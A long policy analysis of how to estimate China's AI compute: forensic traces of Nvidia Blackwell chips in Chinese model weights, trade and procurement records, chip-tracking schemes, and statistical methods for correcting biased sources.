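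Will DePue, the former OpenAI researcher who found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, published his results on 12 November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. He used only the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. The method therefore works only for models with publicly released weights, as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* points out.

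Before training starts, software gives every weight a starting value from a generator whose output looks random but depends only on one number, called the seed. In PyTorch, a common framework for building models, the chip splits this work among many threads that run in parallel, and the number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has.

Kasanmascheff repeats a small example from DePue in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. If 48 workers share the job, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but if 40 share it, the first fills positions 1, 41 and 81. The same numbers land in different places on different chips, so anyone who can recover both the seed and the arrangement learns how many cores the chip had.

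Training overwrites most but not all of a model's starting values. The model has a row of weights for each symbol it can read, and the row for a symbol that never occurs in the training text may stay almost unchanged. DePue collected rows like these and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for any that would reproduce them.

With that many attempts, some combinations will match fairly well by luck. DePue expected the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma, or 8 standard deviations above random variation. This was slightly cautious, since the expected maximum for 6 trillion independent tries is a little over 7. The strongest result for each of the six models in the table was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, which is too high for luck to be a plausible explanation. He also checked the settings he recovered against weights he had kept out of the search.

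| Lab | Earlier model that matches Hopper | Model that matches Blackwell | Chip group | Estimated chips for the training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash, April 2026 | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 |
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Pro, April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 |
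| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3.1-Pro, November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | No estimate |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 |

The B200 and B300 have 148 cores each, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, so the method can distinguish the two groups but not the chips within a group. The six models may come from only five training runs, because Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and could be a further-tuned version of it.

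DePue then tried to recreate the starting values on real chips. A B300 running unmodified PyTorch reproduced, bit for bit, 445 of the 469 rows he had selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. According to the Russian news report *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), another 16 rows matched closely and training had partly altered the other 8. An H100 could not reproduce the V4-Flash rows, but it reproduced all 57,344 surviving values from the older DeepSeek-V3, which the B300 could not. Both DeepSeek models had the same seed, and Kasanmascheff reports that changing it by one broke the matches. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 rows DePue tested from Kimi K3.

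He also compared his readings with 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the readings matched in every case. That is a good record, but a method with a 12% error rate would still get all 24 right about one time in twenty. The tests on physical chips are more convincing, so the case is stronger for V4-Flash and K3 than for the other four models.

The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still match the Hopper pattern rather than the Blackwell one. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on another kind of specialised AI chip, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in it. These results make the Blackwell findings easier to believe, since a faulty method might well have found Blackwells everywhere.

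A lab whose model gives a Hopper reading may still have had Blackwells. The method also can't distinguish the H800, which Chinese firms could once buy openly, from the H100, which they never could, because both chips leave the same pattern. It therefore confirms that DeepSeek started V3 on a Hopper chip, as the lab said, but it can't test Wang's claim about 50,000 H100s.

### From starting values to chips

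Training software normally creates a model's starting values at the beginning of a run, on the same machines that then do the training. A Blackwell pattern in those values therefore makes it likely that Blackwell chips trained the model, but it isn't proof, because creating the values is a tiny part of the work and could have been done on different chips. For V4, this is evidence against the claim that Huawei's Ascend chips did the main training, though they could still have done some of the work.

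DePue found that one other chip, AMD's MI300X, could have produced the pattern, because in a special configuration it has the same layout as the Blackwells. Further numerical details rule it out for V4-Flash, and he considers it very unlikely for the other five models. Even if he is wrong about those five, the labs would still have been using restricted hardware, because the MI300X also needs a licence for export to China.

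The weights contain no record of how many chips a lab used. DePue estimated the numbers in the table from each model's size and training data, assuming that the chips ran at 35% of their peak speed for two to three months in most cases. His figure for V4-Pro is easy to check roughly. The training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and a B200's peak is about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so:

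9.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2,250 × 10¹² × 0.35) ≈ 12.3 billion seconds, or 3.4 million GPU-hours

Over two to three months, that would take 1,600 to 2,300 chips, slightly fewer than DePue's 2,000 to 2,500. His 35% is also realistic, because it equals 17.5% of the 8-bit peak, and DeepSeek got about 17% of that peak from its H800s when it trained V3.

The estimates still depend heavily on the assumptions. DePue's full range for V4-Pro is 750 to 6,000 chips, and The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that he and his colleagues are not confident in the counts. The Russian report gives about 12,000 Blackwells for the five runs together, but the best estimates in the table total 6,600 to 9,250. The two totals probably come from different versions of the study.

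At 2.3 H100e each, 6,600 to 9,250 Blackwells are about 15,000 to 21,000 H100e. That is less than 0.5% of the Institute for Progress's estimate of China's total compute, and less than 2% of the 1.2 million H100e that ChinaTalk finds in large rented clusters abroad. The labs could have trained all six models on rented chips alone. The starting values can't rule out smuggled chips, though, because they are the same wherever a chip is and whoever owns it.

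For the same reason, the study can't show that anyone broke the law. Unemployment Labs knows of no reported licence for exporting these chips to China, but all six models were released before the remote-access rule took effect, when many lawyers thought Chinese firms could legally rent Blackwells abroad. Evidence of where the chips are has to come from other sources. The Vanguard mentions, for example, that someone found B300s exposed on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, though no evidence connects those chips to the six models.

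American officials had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using Blackwells, without publishing evidence. DePue's claim is different because the model files are public and anyone with the right chips can repeat his tests, though few people seem to have done so. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese report, says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but DePue did not name them, and both companies compete with the accused labs. The report also cites an analysis of 14 November that found the public code covered five sets of weights and left out V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

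The Vanguard found no comment from the four labs. Their silence means little, for the same reasons that their silence about hardware in general does. But the labs have the original training records, and one that had started its model on a different chip could embarrass DePue by naming a chip that reproduces the same rows, though none has done so yet.

### Two countries' records of the same trade

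A model file can identify a type of chip but not its location, while customs records document the movement of goods across borders but describe them only vaguely.

When one country sells goods to another, both record the trade. Economists compare the two sets of figures, called mirror statistics, to look for goods that appear in only one country's records. Epoch AI did this for servers and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, more than six times the $0.6 billion of exports to China that Malaysia recorded.

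Comparing China's import figures with Malaysia's export figures is useful because importers and exporters have different reasons to misreport. Dealers can legally sell restricted Nvidia chips inside China, so a Chinese importer risks less by filling out a customs form accurately than a Malaysian exporter does. If smugglers were sending servers from Malaysia to China, an analyst would expect China to record more imports from Malaysia than Malaysia records as exports to China.

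Honest traders also produce gaps between import and export figures. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, but this normally makes a difference of a few per cent, far less than a factor of six. Servers that left Malaysia in December and reached China in January can't explain much of the gap either, because the figures cover two whole years.

Routing is a better explanation. China normally records imports by the country where they were made, while Malaysia records exports by the destination the exporter declared. A server built in Malaysia and resold to China by a Hong Kong dealer would appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Hong Kong. There could be many such servers, because Malaysia is a major hub for AI server production, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains*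 (2025). The two countries may also record the same machine under different product codes, one as a server and the other as computer parts.

An analyst could test the routing explanation by counting Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong together with those to China. If that closed most of the gap, little would be left for smuggling to explain. If the gap stayed at around $3 billion, smuggling would look more likely.

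Suppose, though, that the whole gap of $3.2 billion consisted of smuggled AI chips. At $30,000 for each H100 equivalent:

$3.2 billion ÷ $30,000 ≈ 107,000 H100e

This is about a sixth of the 660,000 smuggled H100e that Epoch AI estimates for all routes through 2025. The true upper limit for the gap is probably lower, because the price of a server includes much besides its AI chips, and many servers have no AI chips. So the trade data are compatible with a lot of smuggling through Malaysia, but they can't confirm Epoch AI's total.

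TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese government figures relayed by a news site and a post on X. They show Malaysia importing $6.45 billion of graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip used for AI) in the first four months of 2025. That is twice the two-year gap in the server figures, so most of the chips either stayed in Malaysia or left by some other path, despite the headline's suggestion that traders were rerouting them to China. Many probably stayed, because Malaysia was filling new data centres. Some of these were for Chinese tenants, and the chips in them count as rented compute rather than smuggled compute.

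DGAP, a German foreign policy think tank, concluded from trade data that Vietnam matters more than Malaysia as a transshipment hub for chips, especially processors. DGAP also warns that not all traded chips are for AI, and customs codes seldom show which ones are.

### Procurement and court records

Individual contracts and shipping documents are much more specific than trade totals. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 such chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also lists 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million.

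A university has no obvious reason to publish a false record of buying Nvidia chips, particularly when Beijing wants it to buy Chinese ones, so these records are more trustworthy than a dealer's boast to a reporter. C4ADS is less neutral than the records it collects, because the US government provides most of its funding, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. But that funding affects which records C4ADS looks for more than what the records contain.

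The chips in both searches were worth $15.1 million. At $30,000 each, that would buy about 500 H100s, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute. Kondi says C4ADS's figure almost certainly understates the true volume, because she examined only a short period of government records and counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. The figure is a minimum if the documents are accurate and the chips arrived.

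This lower bound is so low that both 50,000 and 1 million smuggled chips would be consistent with it. Kondi argues that finding any cases in public records suggests that more exist outside them, which is reasonable but is not enough to estimate how many more.

The total also depends on where and when investigators look. An earlier C4ADS search found $6.48 million of purchases of this kind, nearly four times as much as the new one, because it covered several years of records. The lower new figure therefore doesn't show that such purchases have fallen. For shipments, Tom's Hardware reports that one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, shortly before the US tightened its rules. That day appears to be included in C4ADS's 50 shipments. If it is, missing that day's records would have cut their total value by nearly two-thirds.

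Some of the shipments may also have been harmless. Vietnam has chip-testing facilities, so a chip sent there from Taiwan may only be going for a test. C4ADS found some expensive shipments suspicious because they had very round values and no recorded freight or insurance. But careless paperwork would look similar, and errors in the documents also make the $13.4 million figure less certain.

Enforcement records have the same weakness to a greater degree, because a case appears only after someone has inspected a shipment or opened an investigation. On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers stopped 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million, in the free trade zone of the country's main airport. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that the paperwork described them as electrical components.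 Officers had seized 72 servers in the same zone in June, and they suspect that one syndicate was behind both attempts and three others. The October shipment was worth nearly as much as all 50 that C4ADS found.

These seizures don't show that smuggling through Malaysia grew in 2026. Malaysia began requiring permits to export high-performance American AI chips only in July 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reported. Before then, it was not an offence to export such a server without a permit.

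A count of smuggling cases can badly mislead because it also depends on how many shipments officers inspect. Suppose smugglers send 1,000 shipments through an airport in one year, and officers inspect 1% of them and find 10. The next year smugglers send only 600, but officers inspect 5% and find 30. The number of cases would have tripled while smuggling fell by 40%.

Indictments give more detail than seizures, often including prices, dates and the names of front companies, and prosecutors have to be ready to prove the charges in court. But prosecutors choose cases they think they can win, and the charges remain allegations until a verdict.

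Lists of large data centres also give only a minimum for China's compute. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, charted Chinese AI clusters using Epoch AI's data, counted only verified systems, and told readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Dividing an American total by such a figure will overstate the American lead.

### Chip tracking

Governments and Nvidia are now trying to create the missing records. On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States would have to prove where their chips are. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), they must use Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia tool that verifies the identity and location of its products, and BIS can use the results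 in audits.

A working system of this kind would verify each chip's location. That could settle some of the disputes about Megaspeed, such as the one between Nvidia and Bloomberg over whether 50,000 chips were in a warehouse. Analysts could also estimate smuggling from the number of missing chips, which would be a much better basis than a guess about the detection rate. A missing chip would not necessarily be in China, though, because it might be broken or in storage.

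Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025, covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to El Comercio's *Nvidia refuerza el control de sus chips en centros de datos extranjeros*. That is equal to only about 2% of the roughly 4.5 million chips Nvidia made in 2025 alone. The new requirement should raise coverage, but it comes too late for chips that smugglers took to China in earlier years.

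The tool also verifies the chip, not who is using it. A B200 can be in the Johor data centre where Nvidia expects it and still be used full-time by a lab in Beijing. Location checks can therefore improve estimates of smuggled compute, but they add almost nothing to estimates of rented compute.

Nvidia runs Fleet Intelligence as a managed service. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes the service's original purpose as monitoring the health and integrity of large groups of chips. Nvidia therefore operates the system that would detect diversion, and it is also the company that gains most from a finding that there was none. Audits by BIS reduce this concern, provided that its officers sometimes visit a data centre and check serial numbers themselves. El Comercio reports that Nvidia will also continue its own inspections after delivery, but those have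 the same conflict of interest.

Neither account of the announcement mentions public access. If Nvidia publishes only its conclusions, outsiders will have to trust them, as they did its count of Megaspeed's chips. Publishing totals by country, along with the number of chips it couldn't locate, would let outsiders test its claims without learning its customers' names.

### Asking data centres what they have

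Malaysia plans a law that would require data centre operators to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 (The Vanguard, *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026). The government also wants to know which companies are behind each site. It has approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 are in operation.

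Johari later said that operators need to declare only GPUs subject to American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The chip count would therefore include the chips that matter most for frontier training but omit Chinese-made chips and weaker Nvidia ones. It is also unclear whether operators will have to report chip models and serial numbers. Without the models, a count of 10,000 chips could represent 10,000 H100e of compute or 23,000.

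Electricity figures can't fill that gap. If a chip takes 1.4 kilowatts at full load, including its share of the cooling, a data centre that draws 14 megawatts could be running 10,000 chips at full load or a larger number at partial load. Electricity figures are more useful for catching contradictions. If a site has imported 20,000 chips but draws only enough power for 2,000, the discrepancy needs explaining, though the reason may simply be that the second hall is unfinished.

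Johari told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and said he had asked the United States for a list, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He was speaking against his own interest by admitting that Malaysia lacked basic information it needed to enforce the American restrictions. Older Malaysian assurances about where chips went therefore deserve little weight.

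If Washington supplies the list, it will probably come from exporters' sales records. A Malaysian register copied from those records would match Nvidia's figures without confirming them. The register would be independent evidence only if customs officers checked the list against the chips that arrived.

Malaysia isn't neutral either, because it wants American approval so that chips keep coming, and it wants data centre investors to stay. Johari has urged operators to go ahead with their projects, and at first he said the government had no plans to investigate Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. By late November he said agencies were still verifying the facts about the subsidiary.

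His ministry has no details about the operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, finds this understandable, according to The Straits Times, because operators did not previously have to disclose their customers and most had promised those customers confidentiality. Some landlords provide only the building and power, and may not know who is using the chips inside. Tan wants the government to set up a secure, confidential reporting system. That would encourage honest answers, but researchers outside the government would not see them. The Digital Ministry expects to bring its data centre bill to Parliament in 2027, so even officials may not have complete figures for some time.

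BIS should learn more about customers from the licence applications and monthly reports that its remote-access rule requires. These could give the first official count of large rentals, though the count would leave out rentals below the rule's threshold and those inside the United States.

Outsiders probably won't see these files either. US law keeps export licence applications confidential unless the government decides that releasing them is in the national interest, although committees of Congress can ask for them. BIS could publish a total without naming any company, but it would decide when to release a figure that reflects on its own performance.

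## How to correct an estimate for biased sources

Until BIS or another agency publishes a reliable total, most figures for China's compute will come from people who benefit from a high or low number. Discarding every source with an interest would leave almost nothing, so analysts have to correct for those interests instead. They should find out what a figure counts before adjusting it for bias, because otherwise they may correct an error that doesn't exist.

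1. Match the claims by quantity, unit and date.
2. Trace each claim to its origin, and merge claims that repeat one another.
3. Write down what each speaker gains from a high or low figure before looking at the figure.
4. Use statements against interest as upper or lower bounds.
5. Treat silence as missing data, and assume that the chance of silence depends on what the speaker would have had to report.
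6. Adjust the remaining figures for bias and widen the interval.
7. Publish the result by supply route, and show how it changes when each source is dropped.

### Sorting the claims

Licence figures from November 2026 show why matching comes first. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) reports that the same records, which end on 11 May, show no shipments of the approved chips. Nvidia later shipped a fraction of its H200s and then stopped. The number of chips is 3.4 million, 879,000 or zero, depending on whether it refers to applications, approvals or deliveries by May. Each chip is equivalent to about one H100e, so counting the approvals as deliveries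 would add nearly a fifth to the Institute for Progress's estimate of China's compute in 2026.

The dates behind a claim also need checking. The committee complained that BIS had approved sales to companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, "like Alibaba and Tencent". Tencent was on the list at the time, but RedState notes that Alibaba was added only in June, after the period the records cover. This detail deserves some trust because it weakens the RedState article's own case against the approvals.

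Medical statisticians have a way to separate bias from mismatch. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) compares each study with an imagined perfect version to find flaws in how it was carried out, then compares the perfect version with the question the researchers want to answer. An analyst applying this to Kessler's figure of 200,000 Ascend chips would first judge whether Commerce measured Huawei's capacity correctly, then judge how far a perfect measure of capacity would differ from the number of chips Huawei delivered. Different people can make the two judgments, so one person's opinion of Commerce is less likely to influence both.

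The American intelligence agencies' rules are a good model for the second step. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, from the office that oversees those agencies (ODNI), tells analysts to cite the "most original source" that has the information in usable form. An analyst who did this for DeepSeek's supposed 50,000 H100s would count Wang, Musk and Patel as one source at most, and would use Patel's original wording, "Hopper", rather than "H100".

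ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to describe their sources' motivation, possible bias, access and expertise. It doesn't specify when, but there is good reason to do this before seeing a source's estimate. Someone who already believes that Huawei makes few chips will find Nvidia's motives suspicious if Nvidia's estimate is 1 million chips, but might not think about them if it is 300,000.

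A statement against interest can serve as a bound because people seldom exaggerate in the direction that hurts them. DeepSeek gains little in Washington from admitting that it owns Nvidia chips, so the roughly 12,000 it has acknowledged are a floor for its holdings. Huawei's admission that it couldn't meet demand at home puts a low ceiling on its exports. The bound is less reliable if the speaker has a second audience, as Huawei does in Beijing.

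Some statements put no bound on an estimate. According to RedState, the committee said that every Nvidia and AMD application described the risk of diversion as "low". If applicants give that answer for safe and risky customers alike, it should not change anyone's estimate.

### A model of biased reports

Figures that still disagree after these steps need a model. A simple one is:

log(reported) = log(true) + speaker's bias + error

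Logarithms suit these figures because the disagreements are better described as multiples than as differences. The bias is the part of a speaker's mistake that would recur in other reports of the same kind, and the error is the rest. A speaker with no bias is right on average, while one with a bias of log 2 typically reports twice the true figure. A faulty method can cause bias as easily as a motive to misstate the figure can.

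*Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases* (Radford, Dai and colleagues, 2023) applied a more elaborate model of this kind to 4,609 claims about losses in Ukraine. On 21 September 2022, Russia's defence minister said that 5,937 Russian soldiers had died. Ukraine's defence ministry put the number at 55,510 the same week. The model's estimate was 31,532. Over the war's first year, Russian sources reported about 30% of the estimated number of Russian military deaths. Ukrainian sources reported nearly twice the estimated number, though the data were also consistent with no Ukrainian bias.

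Those biases are relative to the model's own estimate. Radford and colleagues assumed that each source was probably unbiased unless the data suggested otherwise, so an error shared by all the sources would have passed into the result unnoticed.

No statistical method can recover the true number from reports alone. If the true number were twice as high and every speaker's exaggeration factor half as large, the reports would be the same. For example, the figures of 200,000, 805,000 and 1 million for Huawei's chips fit a true value of 805,000, with Commerce too low by a factor of four and Nvidia 24% too high. They fit 400,000 equally well, with Commerce too low by half and the other two figures too high by factors of 2 and 2.5. The reports show only the ratios between the figures, such as Nvidia's being five times Commerce's.

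We can learn a source's biases only if the truth became known in at least one case. DePue had 24 such cases for his test of model files, and the Corona satellites provided one for Soviet missiles. Nobody has audited Huawei's output in any year, so no such case exists for Ascend chips.

Without such a case, the analyst has to supply a prior for the bias, the range of values that seems plausible before seeing the report. Rhodes, Turner and colleagues describe two ways to set one in medicine in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*. Statisticians can use the biases measured in many earlier trials or ask experts to judge each trial. Only expert judgement is available for chips so far.

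The prior changes the result in two ways:

best estimate of log(true) = log(reported) − expected bias

uncertainty = √(error² + uncertainty about the bias²)

Suppose an analyst expects Nvidia to overstate by 25%, and so corrects its figure of 1 million to 800,000. If random error alone could put a figure off by a factor of 1.3 either way (a 90% range), the original interval is 770,000 to 1.3 million. But the analyst isn't sure of the 25%, and thinks the correction could itself be off by a factor of 1.5 either way. The two factors combine to about 1.62, so the new interval is 490,000 to 1.3 million, with almost the same upper end as before.

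Turner and colleagues got a similar result with real data when they adjusted eight studies of a treatment for pregnant women, only one of which was a randomised trial. The combined estimate moved by about 10% and its variance almost tripled, which makes the uncertainty interval about 70% wider.

An easier method is to give suspect sources less weight. Welton (2009) describes this as one of two approaches in medicine, along with modeling the bias of each study. But weighting ignores the direction of the bias, so counting Nvidia's figure at half weight still pulls the average up, though by less.

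### Huawei's output, worked through

The usual average for figures that differ by multiples is the geometric mean. For the three best-known figures for Huawei's 2025 output it is:

(200,000 × 805,000 × 1,000,000)^(1/3) ≈ 544,000

Nvidia's sources for its million included SemiAnalysis, whose analysts produced the 805,000. If the million came from there, the average counts SemiAnalysis twice. Without Nvidia, it falls by about a quarter:

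√(200,000 × 805,000) ≈ 401,000

Nobody has published which estimate the million came from, though, so it may be partly independent.

Neither average is meaningful yet, because each combines two different quantities. Commerce gave a figure for capacity, which is what a factory can make, whereas Patel and colleagues estimated shipments, which are what a company delivers.

Two sources can be matched more closely. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's 2025 shipments at 805,000 chips. Bloomberg's sources implied about 300,000 910Cs, and adding the 152,000 other chips from Patel and colleagues' estimate gives 452,000. The geometric mean of the two totals is about 603,000. The match is imperfect because it uses a number from one source to complete the other and compares production with shipments.

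The bias allowances that follow are illustrative. Patel and colleagues want tighter controls, and a high count of chips made with foreign parts supports their case. Bloomberg's sources were close to Huawei, which gains from looking productive. Both figures therefore get the same allowance, an expected overstatement of 10% that could be off by a factor of 1.5 either way. Random error is again a factor of 1.3.

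| Treatment | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random error only | 603,000 | 501,000–726,000 |
| With separate bias allowances | 548,000 | 390,000–772,000 |
| With one bias shared by both sources | 548,000 | 351,000–857,000 |
| Patel and colleagues only | 732,000 | 451,000–1,186,000 |
| Bloomberg's sources only | 411,000 | 253,000–666,000 |

The first row is suspicious because both inputs lie outside its interval. If random error were the only problem, two sources would disagree this much only about 1% of the time. At least one of them is probably biased or counting something else, but the model can't show which.

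The third row matters because averaging sources reduces their biases only if those biases are unrelated. If both sources relied on the same person at Huawei, averaging them would leave that person's bias in the estimate.

The allowance lowers the estimate by 9%, while dropping one source raises it by a third or lowers it by a quarter, depending on which is dropped. A third independent count would therefore be more useful than an argument about how much to distrust Patel and colleagues. Huawei's reported revenue, which the table doesn't use, is consistent with 400,000 to 800,000 chips, close to the interval in the second row.

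The same test is useful for China's total compute, applied to one supply route at a time, because the total can hide how much the choice of source matters. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e includes 452,000 that were smuggled. Replacing that part with Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 raises the total by only 7%, to 3.0 million, but raises the smuggled share from 16% to 22%.

### When a lab stops naming its chips

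A lab that doesn't disclose its chip count provides no figure for the model, but ignoring its silence also biases the estimate. Suppose five of ten labs disclose their counts, and each has 5,000 chips. Assuming the other five are similar gives a total of 50,000. If labs with more chips are less likely to disclose, and the other five average 10,000, the true total is 75,000. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random".

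The same reasoning applies when a lab stops naming its chips, as DeepSeek did in its main account of V4's training. The numbers in the following example are invented. Before the lab stops naming its chips, an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that it used restricted chips for its new model. Labs that use restricted chips stop naming their hardware 80% of the time. To update the 40% estimate, the analyst also needs to know how often other labs stop.

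If 20% of them do, the probability becomes:

(0.40 × 0.80) ÷ (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20) ≈ 73%

If 60% of them do, it becomes:

(0.40 × 0.80) ÷ (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.60) ≈ 47%

So the same silence is fairly strong evidence under the first assumption and hardly any under the second. The second seems closer to the truth, because labs have many other reasons to go quiet, including a new one created by the remote-access rule.

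A physical trace can make the assumption about silence much less important. Suppose DePue's method finds a Blackwell pattern in 60% of models from labs that used restricted chips (the others used H100s or left no readable trace) and in 5% of models from other labs. Finding the pattern then multiplies the odds that a lab used restricted chips by 12, which raises the 73% estimate to 97% and the 47% estimate to 91%. Unemployment Labs found the pattern in both V4 models, though this doesn't show where the chips were.

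"Used restricted chips" can also cover very different amounts of use. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code is built on weights from the Hopper period but has a small part that matches a B200 or B300. A yes-or-no question would group it with a model that needed thousands of Blackwells.

### Objections to discounting by motive

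Discounting speakers for their motives can itself create a bias. American intelligence agencies made this mistake before the Iraq war. Time's summary of the CIA's later review is roughly that the agency believed Saddam Hussein was lying about his weapons of mass destruction because he had lied about them before. The CIA blamed "analyst liabilities" such as failing to consider Iraq's deceptive behaviour from an Iraqi point of view, according to the National Security Archive (2012), which obtained the review.

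An analyst who is sure that DeepSeek hides chips can treat a denial as what a guilty lab would say, silence as a sign of concealment, and a clean model file as proof that someone removed the traces. The best protection is to decide beforehand what evidence would lower the estimate. Under ODNI's standards, analysts should name such indicators and weigh other explanations. Analysts should also correct for bias in sources they agree with. If they make a 25% allowance for Nvidia's interest in selling chips, they should also make one for an advocate who has spent years defending the export controls.

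The people who set the allowances may be biased themselves. *Biases in Bias Elicitation*, by Manzi and Forster, examines this problem in medical research, where statisticians increasingly ask experts to estimate suspected biases. Structured elicitation, in which experts answer the same precise questions under fixed rules, is one way to limit the problem. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) uses this method to reassess deaths that existing counts miss. For chips, a panel could include people from both sides of the argument over export controls. Each member would give a range for every speaker's bias before seeing the others' answers. If the two sides' ranges barely overlap, publishing an estimate for each side would be better than averaging them, which would hide the disagreement.

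Another danger is correcting for the same bias twice. ChinaTalk's demand count already raises DeepSeek's reported training hours by half because the lab might be understating them. A reader who adds another half for the same reason ends up with 2.25 times the reported hours. Repeated cuts compound too, so if a consultant, a journalist and an official each in turn take 20% off a figure, only 51% of it is left.

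Analysts can also overcorrect from one case to the next. Pollack recalls in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that before the 1991 Gulf War, CIA analysts thought Iraq was much further from a nuclear weapon than inspectors later found. Before the 2003 war, the agencies overestimated Iraq's programmes. The first error may have made the second more likely, since analysts who have missed a hidden programme don't want to miss another. American officials who decide that they underestimated Huawei in June 2025 could overcorrect in the same way.

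Recording each adjustment beside the original figure prevents most cases of correcting for the same bias twice. Tracing claims to their origin also helps, because the original source usually gives the raw number and later versions may already include someone else's adjustment.

The model can still give an interested party's report more weight than a neutral outsider's, which matters because interested parties often know the most. Huawei knows how many chips it shipped, and Nvidia knows what it sold, so discounting them in favour of outsiders could mean replacing knowledge with guesswork. Suppose an insider's report has a random error of only 5% and a bias uncertain by a factor of 1.5, while an unbiased outsider's estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2. After correction, the insider's report should get nearly three times as much weight as the outsider's.

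An insider's estimate loses its advantage over an outsider's if the insider's bias could be as large as the outsider's error. A bias that large is less likely in audited accounts than in remarks on a podcast.

Meeting intelligence standards doesn't guarantee good judgement. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, van Gelder (2019) questions whether different raters would agree when they use the scale to rate analyses against the standards, and whether the scale measures quality at all. An analyst can correctly identify every source's motive and still adjust the estimate by too much or too little.

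### Reducing the incentives

Correction would matter less if speakers had less to gain from a wrong number. Four changes could help, though each has opponents.

**Protected disclosure.** A lab could give its full list of chips to a trusted body that would publish only national totals and promise not to pass the list to enforcers. In the earlier example, disclosing a breakdown was worth $20 million to a lab but added 50 percentage points to its chance of a $200 million punishment. Disclosure would be worthwhile only if protection cut that increase to less than 10 points. A secret list wouldn't impress investors, though, so the lab would also need another reward, such as faster licences.

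Supporters of strict enforcement would call this an amnesty for smugglers. Beijing might forbid labs to give such a list to a foreign body, and labs might not believe the promise. US licence applications are usually confidential, but Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the Nvidia and AMD data. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* calls the release unusual. The release gave the public better figures, but companies now have more reason to be careful about what they tell BIS.

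**Independent audit.** An auditor can check a random sample instead of every chip. If they pick 300 at random from a complete list and find them all, they can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% are missing. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips had been missing, a random sample of ten would have included at least one missing chip about 99% of the time. The hard part is getting a complete list and permission to enter every building.

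Nvidia would probably resist an auditor it didn't choose, because the findings could expose it to fines and reveal its customers. Data centre operators have promised those customers confidentiality, and China is unlikely to admit American inspectors. An auditor paid by Nvidia would be easier to arrange, but would have a reason to favour Nvidia because it would want to be hired again.

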